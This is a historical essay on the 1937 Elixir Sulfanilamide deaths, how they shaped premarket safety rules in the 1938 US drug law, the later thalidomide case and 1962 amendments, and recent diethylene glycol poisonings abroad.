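# The 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, the 1938 drug law, and the claim that regulation waits for disaster

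## The poisoning of autumn 1937 and the law in force

Elixir Sulfanilamide was a liquid medicine that the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, sold across the United States in September and October 1937. Nearly three quarters of it was diethylene glycol, a sweet, poisonous industrial solvent, and it killed about 105 people, roughly a third of them children. In June 1938 Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (the 1938 Act), which for the first time made manufacturers submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Many writers have since cited these events to argue that governments regulate dangerous products only after people die, and the case now comes up in the debate over how to regulate advanced artificial intelligence.

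### What the 1906 Act punished

In 1937 the federal law on medicines was still the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 (the 1906 Act). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then part of the Department of Agriculture, enforced it mainly through two offences. Misbranding meant selling a drug with a false or misleading label, or one that failed to list certain substances, including morphine and heroin. Adulteration meant selling a drug that fell short of the strength or purity its name or label promised. Selling a poisonous drug was neither offence if the drug matched its maker's description. For food, however, adding a harmful poison counted as adulteration.

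Congress had amended the drug rules once, in 1912, after the Supreme Court held in 1911 that misbranding did not cover claims about what a medicine could cure. The amendment outlawed "false and fraudulent" claims of that kind, but the word "fraudulent" greatly weakened it, because prosecutors had to show that the seller meant to deceive. David Cavers, a law professor who had helped to draft a bill to replace the 1906 Act, described the FDA in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* as by and large a policing body that acted "after the event". The bill had been before Congress since 1933.

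A company could therefore sell a new drug nationwide without testing its safety and break no federal law, so long as the label was accurate. Selling toxic drugs was bad for business but not illegal, as Ballentine (1981) put it in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, an article in the FDA's magazine. The nearest thing to a safety check was an optional review by the Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, which the American Medical Association (AMA), a private organization, ran to evaluate new drugs. Massengill never submitted the elixir to the Council, according to a later report on the poisoning by Geiling, a University of Chicago pharmacologist.

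### The recipe

Sulfanilamide, the first of the sulfa drugs, cured streptococcal infections that had often killed. By 1937, doctors had used it for some time as tablets and powder. Patients needed large doses, and the pills tasted bad and upset the stomach, as Frances Kelsey recalled in *Autobiographical Reflections*. Children balked at them. Enthusiasm for the drug had also outpaced research. According to the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy (AIHP), medical journals were printing warnings about its side effects, and in the summer of 1937 the FDA surveyed its manufacturers and drafted an outline for regulating it. The agency was therefore already watching the drug, but it did not know about the solvent that one company was about to put it in.

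In June a Massengill salesman reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid version. Sulfanilamide dissolves poorly in water and alcohol, the usual bases for liquid medicines, and the company's chief chemist, Harold Cole Watkins, tried one solvent after another until he found that diethylene glycol worked. According to Global Health NOW's *Elixir Sulfanilamide*, the finished product was about 10% sulfanilamide, 72% diethylene glycol and 16% water, with small amounts of raspberry extract, saccharin, caramel and the red dye amaranth. Massengill's control laboratory approved the mixture after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it on animals.

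A federal agent who visited the Bristol plant told his chief that the company seemed to "just throw drugs together", a remark that TIME's *Medicine* column printed on November 1, 1937. The local Chamber of Commerce answered that Massengill had well-equipped laboratories and six graduate pharmaceutical chemists. Both descriptions could be true, because the staff were able to make a stable, palatable solution to a consistent recipe but had no legal reason to investigate it further.

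The label listed no ingredient except sulfanilamide. Its directions were to begin with two or three teaspoonfuls every four hours. A patient who followed them around the clock would have drunk 60 to 90 millilitres on the first day, including roughly 43 to 65 millilitres of diethylene glycol. The first shipments left on September 4. Massengill had a total stock of 240 gallons. It sent out 633 commercial shipments and 671 samples for physicians, according to Buratovich (2022), *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*.

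### Tulsa and the two telegrams

People began to die before the end of September, in several states at once, but nobody connected the cases until six patients in Tulsa, Oklahoma, had died of kidney failure after taking the same red medicine. On October 11 the president of the county medical society, James Stephenson, telegraphed the AMA to ask what was in it. The AMA did not know the product and wired Massengill. According to Appalachian History's *My chemists and I deeply regret the fatal results*, the owner, Samuel Evans Massengill, disclosed the formula but urged the AMA to keep it confidential, and suggested that patients had mixed the elixir with other drugs. He and Watkins admitted that they had run no toxicity tests. Watkins then swallowed small amounts of the solvent and the elixir to show his confidence in them, and felt no ill effects. This was a poor test because patients were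 taking the elixir by the spoonful six times a day.

The AMA's laboratory soon identified diethylene glycol as the likely poison, and the association issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths on October 14 from a physician in New York. No part of the federal system had detected them. An inspector from the Kansas City office confirmed that eight children and one adult had died in Tulsa, and the agency sent inspectors to Bristol and the company's branch offices.

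They found that Massengill already knew. On October 15 it had sent about 1,100 telegrams asking salesmen, druggists and doctors to return the product. The message did not give a reason or suggest any urgency, and most recipients ignored it, according to Munsey's *The bottle that contained a fatal remedy* (2008). Four days later, at the FDA's insistence, the company sent a second message, which called the return "imperative" and warned, "Product may be dangerous to life."

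The FDA assigned almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to the search, and state and local health officials joined them. They followed shipping records to wholesalers, then drugstores, then patients. At one business they went through 20,000 sales slips. They also tracked down the firm's 200 salesmen. One of them, in Texas, gave up his distribution list only after state authorities jailed him. Pharmacies in East St. Louis, Illinois, had filled 49 prescriptions, some of which identified the patient only by a note such as "Betty Jane, 9 months old".

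Some doctors helped a great deal. One postponed his wedding to look for a three-year-old whose family had moved into the mountains. Others hid what they had done. A South Carolina physician told an inspector that he had given the elixir to five people and that none had died, though four of his patients had. The inspector asked around town, heard about a dead lumber-mill worker, and followed the man's sister to a grave in the woods. By local custom, the family had left his medicines on the mound, including a bottle that still held an ounce of elixir.

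By mid-November, searchers had accounted for all but a few ounces of the elixir, an FDA official told the Associated Press. Much of this work relied on company records, state police powers, press warnings and druggists' willingness to hand over stock, rather than on federal legal power.

### What the solvent did, and who showed it

Diethylene glycol had been in commercial use as an industrial solvent only since 1928, according to *Neurological Manifestation of Recreational Fatal and Near-Fatal Diethylene Glycol Poisonings*. The body breaks it down into two acids, and researchers now think that one, diglycolic acid, causes most of the harm by building up in kidney tubule cells and killing them. The kidneys then produce less urine and eventually none, and waste accumulates in the blood. Victims had nausea, severe abdominal pain, stupor and convulsions, and doctors in 1937 had no antidote. Ballentine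 says the illness lasted one to three weeks, while Buratovich says two to seven days.

Watkins could have learned much of this from a library. Several medical journals had published studies showing that diethylene glycol was toxic and could damage the kidneys, and one pharmacology journal had published work on the glycols in 1931 and on diethylene glycol itself in 1937. The FDA had advised against glycols in food. Kelsey reports that at about the same time, a Canadian firm asked its government for permission to replace the alcohol in its vanilla extract with diethylene glycol. Government pharmacologists replied that they knew nothing about its toxicity and wanted more information, and the firm withdrew the request when news of the elixir arrived.

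After the AMA analyzed the bottle, the cause of death was still in dispute. Sulfanilamide itself was new and poorly understood. On October 18 the AMA listed three possible causes: a manufacturing error, a breakdown of the sulfanilamide in the mixture, or one of the other ingredients, according to a United Press report reprinted in US Deadly Events' *1937 — Sep-Oct, Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoning due to addition of diethylene glycol*. Identifying the cause required animal tests. The FDA lacked the laboratories and staff for them, so it turned to Geiling, who had helped it on earlier cases and who worked alongside the AMA.

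Geiling set up studies of short-term and long-term poisoning in dogs, rabbits and rats, and perhaps monkeys. Kelsey described the rat experiment in some detail. The animals sat in cages above large glass funnels that drained into measuring cylinders, so that the students could track each group's urine. Geiling's team gave the groups different liquids:

- sulfanilamide alone
- diethylene glycol alone
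- the elixir as Massengill sold it
- the flavorings and other minor ingredients
- a harmless liquid, for comparison
- a fresh mixture of sulfanilamide and diethylene glycol, made in the laboratory.

In every group that received diethylene glycol, the rats' urine turned red, decreased and then stopped, and the rats soon died. The experiment tested all three of the AMA's possible explanations. The solvent killed rats without sulfanilamide, so a reaction between the two was not needed to explain the deaths. The laboratory's own mixture also killed rats, so a bad batch at the factory could not be the reason. Kelsey thought that testing the product on a few rats would have revealed the danger before it went on sale.

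Frances Kelsey's part in this was small, and she said so. Geiling required all his graduate students to help, and her task was to watch the rats. She had not yet finished her doctorate, and admitted that she did not grasp the importance of the case at the time. The preliminary report published that autumn had three authors, and she was not one of them. Popular biographies often exaggerate her role. Thackray Health Heroes' *Frances Oldham Kelsey (1914-2015)* credits her with proving the cause of 107 deaths. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives* is closer to her account, describing her as helping as Geiling's student, though it wrongly places Geiling at the FDA. The exaggeration probably comes from her later work as an FDA reviewer. In the early 1960s she refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad, and the story is neater if she had solved the earlier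 case too.

### How many died, and how many might have

The usual death toll is 105, a figure from medical histories such as Wax (1995), *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*. Akst, in *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, divides it into 71 adults and 34 children. Munsey gives 107. Contemporary counts were lower. The Associated Press reported 73 on November 15, 1937, a day before the date on the Secretary of Agriculture's report to the Senate on the disaster. In December, TIME's *Medicine* column printed the FDA's tally of 73 deaths directly caused by the drug and another 20 for which the agency had not established that the drug alone was responsible. Geiling wrote of at least 76 deaths.

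The death counts differ partly because of when they were made, since investigators kept finding cases that doctors had not reported, and partly because the cause of death was hard to assign. These patients were already ill, some of them seriously, and a rural doctor with thin records could find it hard to tell whether a patient had died from a streptococcal infection or from the elixir taken to treat it. US Deadly Events, which draws on research by the physician Barbara Martin, lists victims by state, and its figures add up to between 98 and 106. One doubtful case is a four-year-old boy in Florida whose death one physician blamed on the elixir and another did not. The difference between 98 and 107 deaths does not affect the argument over the law.

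Popular accounts often say that the recall saved some 4,000 lives. Searchers recovered 234 gallons and 1 pint of the 240 gallons, leaving 5 gallons and 7 pints, or about 22 litres. If that quantity killed 105 people, each gallon killed about 18. At the same rate, the recovered stock would have killed roughly 4,200.

That calculation assumes that patients would have drunk every recovered gallon, in similar doses and with similar results, and that nobody would have stopped the sales in the meantime. But the AMA had broadcast its warning before the search was well under way, and doctors who watched several patients die would have stopped prescribing the elixir. Both would lower the estimate. The estimate also depends heavily on how much elixir remained. Buratovich reports that searchers had 228 gallons by the end of October, and with that figure the same method gives about 2,000 deaths. The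 figure of 4,000 is best read as the toll if nobody had noticed anything until the stock ran out.

According to AIHP, more than 300 people who took the elixir were hospitalized, so about a third of those with recognized poisoning died.

### The charge, the fine and the claims

The FDA's legal authority to act against the drug rested on the word "elixir". By pharmaceutical convention an elixir contains alcohol, and Massengill's product had none, so the agency could call it misbranded. It made 25 seizures on that ground. If the product had been labelled a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no authority to ensure its recovery and many more people would probably have died. The claim about authority is a fair reading of the 1906 Act. The claim about deaths is less certain, because so much of the recovery depended on voluntary returns and state officials. Walter Campbell, the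 head of the FDA, complained publicly about having to proceed on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding". He wanted a new law and so had good reason to stress the point, but he described his position accurately.

Massengill expressed regret but denied fault. In a statement of October 23, he said that there had been no error in manufacture and that his company had supplied a legitimate professional demand and could not have foreseen the results. He added, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." To the AMA he wrote, "I have violated no law." Geiling's rat experiments support his point about manufacture, because the product was exactly what the company had meant to make. The journals contradict his claim about foresight. His local medical society nonetheless passed a vote of confidence in him. Buratovich dates Watkins's suicide to January 17, 1939, some fifteen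 months after the deaths, though many retellings imply that it followed at once.

Massengill was nearly right about the law. The government could not prosecute him under the 1906 Act for the deaths, so it charged him over the label. Some sources put the penalty at $16,800 and others at about $26,000, and two official notices of judgment account for the difference. The first, *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, held by the National Library of Medicine, covers shipments from Tennessee to fourteen states. Massengill's lawyers argued that the charges did not amount to an offence. The court agreed on some counts but not others, and he pleaded guilty and paid $16,800. TIME reported this case in October 1938, and many later writers mention only this fine. The second notice, held by the same library under the same title, records another guilty plea and a fine of $9,300, which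 brings the total to $26,100.

The fines together total $26,100. Buratovich says that Massengill pleaded guilty to 174 counts, which works out to exactly $150 per count, so the larger total is almost certainly right. It amounts to about $250 for each of the 105 deaths. Both notices list adulteration as well as misbranding, but for drugs, the adulteration charge also concerned a product's failure to match its description.

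The company paid far more in civil claims than in federal fines. Relatives of the dead began to sue almost immediately, and by October 1938 they had collected over $150,000. Buratovich puts the final total of claims at more than half a million dollars, around twenty times the fines and well above the $300,000 in assets that TIME reported for the firm in 1937. The company paid without admitting liability.

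## How the deaths changed the bill before Congress, 1933 to 1938

When the elixir reached pharmacies, a bill to replace the 1906 Act had been before Congress for more than four years. The historian Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, traces the bill to a routine letter on how much lead arsenate, an insecticide, the FDA would tolerate on fruit. Rexford Tugwell, the new Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, sent the letter back early in 1933. Walter Campbell went to explain it to him, moved on to the other faults of the 1906 Act, and left with permission to draft a new law. FDA officials and department lawyers did most of the drafting, with help from three outside lawyers, including Cavers. Royal Copeland, a physician and New York senator who had once run New York City's health department, introduced the bill on June 12, 1933, and later admitted that he had not read all of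 it.

Cavers thought there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. Food and drug companies depended on their customers' goodwill. They feared that if they killed the bill, they would lose some of that goodwill and face another campaign anyway. Most of them therefore tried to narrow the bill, and its supporters spent five years trying to keep the parts they thought essential.

### Seizures, advertising and apples

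Under the 1906 Act the FDA could go to court to seize a suspect product wherever it found one, and a manufacturer who wanted to defend it had to do so in each of those courts. The Proprietary Association, which represented makers of packaged medicines, led the campaign against these multiple seizures. In the spring of 1935 Senator Josiah Bailey of North Carolina, the home of the Vick Chemical Company, proposed to allow only one seizure of a misbranded product until the government had won its case, unless the FDA first showed a court that the product was "imminently dangerous to health". The Senate adopted his amendments by 44 votes to 29 and passed the bill on May 28.

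Cavers objected that a medicine can kill without being poisonous. Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold for diabetes, was harmless in itself, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die. Two years later the FDA seized the elixir 25 times under its old, unrestricted power. Bailey's rule would probably have allowed these seizures too, since the elixir was plainly dangerous, but only after a court hearing, and patients would have still been taking it in the meantime.

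The dispute over advertising did more damage to the bill. The 1906 Act covered labels but not advertisements, and radio had made that gap much larger. Junod's example is Crazy Water Crystals, a laxative. Its package described it only as a natural combination of minerals, but its radio advertisements promised relief from arthritis and kidney trouble. Copeland's bill gave the FDA control of such claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already policed advertising in general, wanted to keep the job, and many medicine makers supported it. For a first offence, the FTC could only order the advertiser to stop.

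On June 19, 1936, the House voted 151 to 27 for its own version of the bill, which put the FTC in charge of all advertising. Copeland hurriedly drafted a compromise that gave the FDA control only over advertising that affected health, and the Senate accepted it. Late the next evening, a Tennessee congressman asked the House whether it wanted to hand enforcement to Tugwell, whom many members disliked, or leave it with a commission that included their former colleagues. The House rejected the compromise, 190 to 70, and that Congress ended without passing the bill.

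Apple growers had a different complaint, which concerned limits on insecticide residue. To keep fruit with too much residue off the market, the FDA had to persuade a jury that a tiny amount was dangerous. The bill would let the Secretary of Agriculture set a legal limit, so the government would only have to prove that the fruit exceeded it. The growers remembered that Tugwell had tightened the existing limit for lead arsenate in 1933, even though his superior soon relaxed it. They wanted judges to be free to decide the scientific facts instead of having to accept the Secretary's findings whenever substantial evidence supported them.

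Copeland introduced the bill again in January 1937, and the Senate passed it on March 9 without a general debate. It went to a House committee whose chairman, Clarence Lea, was one of the FTC's main champions. The bill was still in committee in September, when Massengill began shipping the elixir.

### Harms that had not moved Congress

Other products had injured far more people than the elixir did. In 1930, people in the South and Midwest began to lose the use of their legs, and often their hands, after drinking "Jake", an alcoholic ginger extract popular during Prohibition. A Boston company had replaced much of the ginger resin with a cheap chemical that damages nerves. The number of victims is uncertain. The Evening Star's *"Jake" Paralysis* (1931) reports that two doctors told a medical meeting in July 1931 that the number was about 15,000. John Parascandola's *The Public Health Service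 and Jamaica Ginger Paralysis in the 1930s* (1995) gives an estimate of tens of thousands and reports that a victims' association claimed 35,000 members. Few victims died, but many never fully recovered.

As with the elixir, selling an untested product was not illegal. The drug charge was that the extract did not meet the official standard for ginger. The company's two owners were each fined $1,000 and given suspended prison sentences, though one later had to serve his. Congress amended the 1906 Act in 1930, but the amendment dealt with the quality of canned food.

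Dinitrophenol, an industrial chemical used in munitions, became a slimming drug after Stanford researchers published a study of it in 1933. Well over 100,000 people took it within a year, according to *2,4 Dinitrophenol as Medicine*. *Runaway uncoupling in 2,4-dinitrophenol poisoning* describes how some users developed cataracts and went blind, and others died as their bodies overheated. Colman (2007), in *Dinitrophenol and obesity*, writes that thousands suffered irreversible harm before mainstream doctors abandoned the drug, and that federal regulators could not act against it until the 1938 Act. One reason, according to Cavers, is that the 1906 Act defined a drug as something meant to treat or prevent disease, so a product sold only to make people thinner was not legally a drug.

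The FDA made sure that Congress knew about cases of this kind. The law forbade agencies to spend public money on lobbying, so FDA staff assembled an exhibit of products that the 1906 Act could not reach or could reach only with difficulty. A reporter named it the "American Chamber of Horrors". According to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's own history, it included Banbar, Radithor (a radium tonic that killed its users slowly), and an eyelash dye that had permanently blinded at least one woman. Eleanor Roosevelt went to see the exhibit. Ruth Lamb, the FDA's chief education officer, wrote a book with the same title, which helped to win over women's organizations. Cavers credited much of the exhibit's publicity to the companies that denounced it. These efforts still did not get a new law through both chambers.

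### What the elixir added

The bills of 1933 to 1937 would have outlawed dangerous drugs, which the 1906 Act did not. Copeland's original text treated a drug as adulterated if it "is or may be dangerous to health" when used as the label directed. But the FDA could have enforced that rule only once a drug was on sale. Cavers wrote that the disaster might quite possibly have happened even if one of these bills had been law in 1937. The FDA could have seized the elixir for being dangerous, rather than for being misnamed, but no official would have examined it before patients drank it.

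The drafters had left out any general system of advance permission. They had been told to revise the law but keep its existing approach of acting against violations after they occurred. In 1939, Cavers thought that licensing would have protected consumers much better but that Congress would never have accepted it. He also doubted that anyone yet knew how to license foods and drugs in general. The 1933 bill contained one small licensing scheme, for foods such as crabmeat and oysters that might be contaminated during packing, and even that worried the food industry.

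After the deaths, a version of the idea that Cavers had thought politically impossible met almost no resistance. During the special session in autumn 1937, Copeland introduced a separate bill, S. 3073. It banned the interstate sale of any drug not generally recognized as safe, unless the Secretary of Agriculture had found it "not unsafe for use" and notified its packer. Virgil Chapman, a Kentucky congressman, introduced a fuller bill, H.R. 9341, in the House. The Senate passed Copeland's bill without debate on May 5, 1938. The House committee added Chapman's text to the main bill with minor changes, and that text became section 505 of the 1938 Act.

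Copeland's bill, which the Senate had passed without debate, required premarket approval, meaning a favorable finding before a drug could be sold. Section 505 of the law was weaker on this point. It required only premarket notification, so the sale could go ahead if the government did nothing.

### How section 505 worked

The rule applied only to a "new drug", which the U.S. Congress's *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) defined in two parts. The first covered a drug whose composition qualified experts did not generally recognize as safe for the uses on its label, unless the 1906 Act had already applied to the drug and its label kept the same claims about how to use it. The second covered a drug that experts had come to accept as safe through studies but that had not yet been used widely or for long outside them.

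Nobody could ship a new drug across state lines until an application for it had taken effect. The application had to contain:

- full reports of the studies done to show whether the drug was safe
- a full list of its components
- a full statement of its composition
- a description of how, where and under what controls it was made
- samples, if the Secretary asked for them
- the proposed labels.

The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the Secretary acted first. He could postpone the date, by written notice, to no more than 180 days after filing. To block the drug, he had to give the company a chance to be heard and then issue an order refusing the application. He could refuse it if the safety tests were inadequate, if the results showed the drug was unsafe or failed to show it was safe, if the manufacturing controls were poor, or if he had too little information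 to decide.

These grounds put the burden of proof on the company, since the Secretary did not have to show that a drug was harmful. But the government had to act within sixty days, or the company could legally sell the drug. No approval was required, although the FDA's *Part II* calls this "pre-market approval". *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Lehnhard, 1973) more accurately says that the manufacturer could go ahead unless the FDA found in time that safety had not been established. A company was not allowed to mention in its advertising that its application had taken effect.

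The 1938 law also did not require a company to prove that its drug worked. Lehnhard notes that the FDA did consider effectiveness when it judged safety, which makes sense, because a risk that is acceptable in a cure for a fatal infection is not acceptable in a useless pill. In 1962, Congress added a separate requirement to prove effectiveness.

A company could appeal a refusal to a federal court, but the court had to accept the Secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. The apple growers were fighting this standard in the same bill. The Secretary could also suspend an application already in effect if new evidence showed that the drug was unsafe or if the company had made an important false statement. Most of the 1938 Act came into force a year after it was signed, but section 505 and the ban on drugs that were dangerous when used as directed applied at once.

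If section 505 had been in force in 1937 and Massengill had filed an application on July 1, the elixir would have counted as a new drug. Sulfanilamide tablets were already in use, but the definition depended on a drug's composition, and no body of experts regarded sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol as safe. The company would have had no safety studies to report, and it would have had to name the solvent to officials who could look it up. The FDA could have refused the application for lack of tests, without doing any animal tests of its own. If nobody had read the application, however, it would have taken effect on August 30, and the first shipments could have left on September 4, as they did.

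If Massengill had not applied, every shipment would have been illegal, whatever the product was called. A first offence carried up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both.

On a literal reading, the exemption for older drugs meant that the elixir was not a new drug in June 1938, because Massengill had sold it while the 1906 Act was in force. If the company had put it back on sale with the same directions, section 505 would not have applied. The government would have had to stop it under the ban on dangerous drugs, which supporters of the bill had been proposing since 1933.

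The 1938 Act gave the FDA no power to order a recall either. Its enforcement chapter provided for injunctions, prosecutions and seizures through the courts. The FDA could now seize a dangerous drug in many places at once, but it still had to persuade a company to send out telegrams asking for bottles back.

### Cause, speed and content

The evidence is best for the claim that the deaths changed what was in the law. Short accounts of the case tend to merge this with two other claims, that the deaths caused the law and that they hastened it. Cavers, who knew the earlier drafts as well as anyone, called the deaths "directly responsible" for the new provision, and none of the main bills before the deaths had contained anything like it. The effect was narrow, since the deaths did not lead Congress to give the FDA control of advertising or make the apple growers give up.

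The claim that the deaths caused the law is much weaker. Before the deaths, the Senate had passed versions of the bill in 1935 and 1937, and the House had passed one in 1936. *Elixirs, diluents* nevertheless describes the 1938 Act as a reaction to the calamity, and Lehnhard wrongly writes that Congress took no action toward a new law until it happened. A new law would very likely have replaced the 1906 Act at some point, though without the elixir it would probably have had no section 505.

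It is harder to tell whether the deaths hastened the law. Ballentine thinks they did, and writes that by 1937 most of the arguments were over but the bill had stalled. The dates only partly support this. The House did not pass the bill in the special session that autumn, when the deaths were in the news. The dispute over advertising, which had blocked the bill in 1936, ended only in March 1938, when Congress passed a separate law giving the FTC stronger powers over food and drug advertisements. Lea and his allies had started work on that plan before the deaths. The new law secured the FTC's position, which removed the main reason for holding back Copeland's bill, and Lea's committee reported the bill to the House in April.

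Apple growers then nearly stopped the bill. The committee's version let anyone affected by a new regulation ask any of more than eighty federal district courts to block it, so a single judge could have suspended a regulation for the whole country. More than six months after the deaths, Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, wrote that his department would rather keep the old law than accept this clause, even though the old law had let Massengill sell a drug without testing its safety. The House passed the bill on June 1 with the clause still in it. Negotiators from the two chambers softened the clause, and the House gave its final agreement on June 13. Copeland died four days later, of an illness that Cavers said overwork had made worse, and President Roosevelt signed the law on June 25.

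The deaths may still have made it harder for the House to let the bill lapse a second time, which would have forced supporters to start again in 1939. They therefore probably sped up the bill's passage, but the record doesn't show by how much. Junod, who believes that the horror of the deaths pushed the bill through, repeats a story from Lamb's papers about a rumored film in which Shirley Temple would play a child killed by the elixir. The rumor supposedly enraged one of the last holdouts in the Senate. Junod does not vouch for the story, and it fits the record badly, because the Senate approved both Copeland's drug bill and the final text without debate, and the main resistance in 1938 was in the House.

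The FDA's *Part II* credits a "public outcry" with reshaping the drug provisions and propelling the bill through Congress. An older version of the FDA's history added that this was neither the first nor the last time Congress sent a president a public health bill only after a disaster. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, note that scholars now commonly say new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. They call this the "tragedy narrative" and contrast it with capture theory, which holds that industries shape regulation to suit themselves. In the version they quote from the political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg, a dramatic event rouses public opinion, and the outcry drives elected officials to regulate.

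The middle step is the doubtful one here. Cavers wrote that the bill "never became the object of widespread public attention", even among people who followed national affairs. He counted one front-page mention in the *New York Times* in five years, in a report of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He blamed newspapers and magazines that feared losing advertising income, and a president who never made the bill a priority. Five months after the bill became law, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA asking what had happened to it.

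Cavers had a grievance against the press, and he was describing attention to the bill rather than to the deaths, which newspapers did cover. People can be horrified by a poisoning without knowing that a drug bill exists, and members of Congress may respond to that horror or share it. Both chambers asked the Secretary of Agriculture for a report on the elixir. The organized pressure Cavers describes came mainly from women's groups, which had been working on the bill for years before the elixir was invented.

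A disaster was not enough on its own either, since the ginger paralysis of 1930 had not led to a new drug law. The differences between the cases may explain why the elixir deaths did. The ginger drinkers were mostly men looking for alcohol during Prohibition, and few of them died, whereas the elixir killed sick children whose doctors had prescribed it. Congress also had no bill to replace the drug law in 1930, but by the autumn of 1937 the Senate had already passed Copeland's.

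## Drug laws after 1938 and in other countries

The best-known test of premarket notification came in September 1960, when the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the sedative, according to Clarke, in *50 Years Ago*. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had watched the rats for Geiling in 1937 and joined the agency only weeks before. John Swann, the agency's historian, describes her review in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. She found Merrell's clinical evidence closer to testimonials than to science, and it lacked the long-term toxicity data she thought a sedative needed. She returned the application as incomplete before the sixty days allowed by section 505 ran out.

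Early in 1961 Kelsey learned from a British medical journal, not from Merrell, that thalidomide could damage nerves in the hands and feet. She then asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy, partly because her wartime research had dealt with drugs that cross the placenta. Merrell appealed to her superior, who backed her. Late that year a pediatrician in Germany and a gynecologist in Australia independently linked the drug to babies born with stunted or missing limbs. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

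Thalidomide caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide by Swann's figures, and more than 10,000 according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The 1938 Act kept the drug off the US market, but about 17 of the cases were in the United States. In seven of them the parents had brought the drug from abroad. The other ten came from Merrell's trial, because companies could still give unapproved drugs to doctors for investigation. More than 1,000 doctors had given thalidomide to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women, while the FDA had assumed that a few dozen doctors were taking part.

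*History of Federal Regulation*, a page on a website critical of the FDA, gives Kelsey less credit, calling her refusal more a matter of bureaucratic delay than of investigation. It points out that FDA officials had not suspected that the drug caused birth defects. They had not predicted the limb defects, but Kelsey had asked about pregnancy months before anyone connected the defects to the drug, and Merrell had no good answer. Section 505 put the burden of proof on the company, so she could stop thalidomide without knowing what was wrong with it.

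### How thalidomide carried a bill about prices

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought its prices were too high. His bill would have made each company share a new patent with competitors after three years, for a royalty of about 8%. It also required proof that drugs worked, an issue that came up in the hearings when a former drug executive said some products didn't. The industry, the AMA and many medical researchers opposed the bill, and at first the White House did not support it.

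The news from Europe did not change this at once. Helen Taussig, a Johns Hopkins cardiologist who had seen the injured babies there, told Congress about them in 1962. A couple of newspaper reports followed, and then interest faded. In July, Kefauver and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey and the near miss to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page, and it was then widely covered. Kefauver brought his bill back with provisions the FDA had drafted to prevent another thalidomide. The rules on patents and prices were dropped. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously on October 2, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later.

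The 1962 amendments changed several things:

- A company had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, using adequate and well-controlled clinical studies.
- Premarket approval replaced premarket notification, and the FDA had 180 days to evaluate an application.
- The FDA gained more control over clinical trials, and patients had to give informed consent.
- Companies had to keep records of side effects and report them promptly.
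- Good manufacturing practice became a legal requirement, and inspectors could see more of a company's records.
- The FDA took over the advertising of prescription drugs from the FTC, which had won that fight in 1938.

The elixir deaths had led Congress to add a new rule to a pending bill. The thalidomide disaster mostly increased support in Congress for an effectiveness rule that Kefauver had already written, although it also led Congress to add the new controls on drug trials. Thalidomide, unlike the elixir, did most of its harm outside the United States.

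### Diethylene glycol after 1937

The United States has had no comparable mass poisoning from diethylene glycol in a medicine since 1937. The 1938 Act is probably part of the reason, though American drug makers had also learned from the elixir what the solvent does. In other countries the same poison has kept killing people, most of them children. *Contaminated medicines and integrity of the pharmaceutical excipients supply chain* (2025), a joint study by the United Nations drugs and crime office (UNODC) and the World Health Organization (WHO), attributes the poisonings to weak oversight of the trade in inactive ingredients (excipients). The two bodies count at least 25 incidents and more than 1,300 deaths in 90 years, according to LENA's *WHO UNODC warn against contaminated medicines*. Massengill's elixir accounts for at most about a twelfth of those deaths.

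In Haiti in 1996, researchers identified 109 children with acute kidney failure, of whom 88 died. A local manufacturer had made fever and cough syrups with what it believed was glycerine, a harmless sweet liquid. The liquid came from an unknown Chinese company through a Dutch trader, in drums labelled 98% glycerine. It was only about 54% glycerine, and much of the rest was diethylene glycol. A laboratory had told the trader that the batch was impure, but the trader did not warn the manufacturer.

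The poisonings in Panama in 2006 and 2007, with 365 reported deaths, happened in much the same way. A Chinese producer exported an industrial liquid as "TD glycerin", where "TD" was short for "substitute". A Spanish trader sold it on to a Panamanian company, which renamed it "glycerine", changed its shelf life from one year to four, and sold it to the government. Neither the traders nor the government laboratory that made the medicine tested the liquid.

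Watkins chose diethylene glycol as an ingredient in Massengill's elixir, so a reviewer who read his formula could have stopped it. In Haiti and Panama, the formulas themselves were acceptable. Diethylene glycol is cheaper than glycerine and looks much like it, so someone in the supply chain could profit by swapping them, and a review of the formula before sale could not detect the swap. Preventing it takes a test of each incoming drum, a factory inspector who checks that the test was done, and a penalty large enough to make skipping the test unprofitable.

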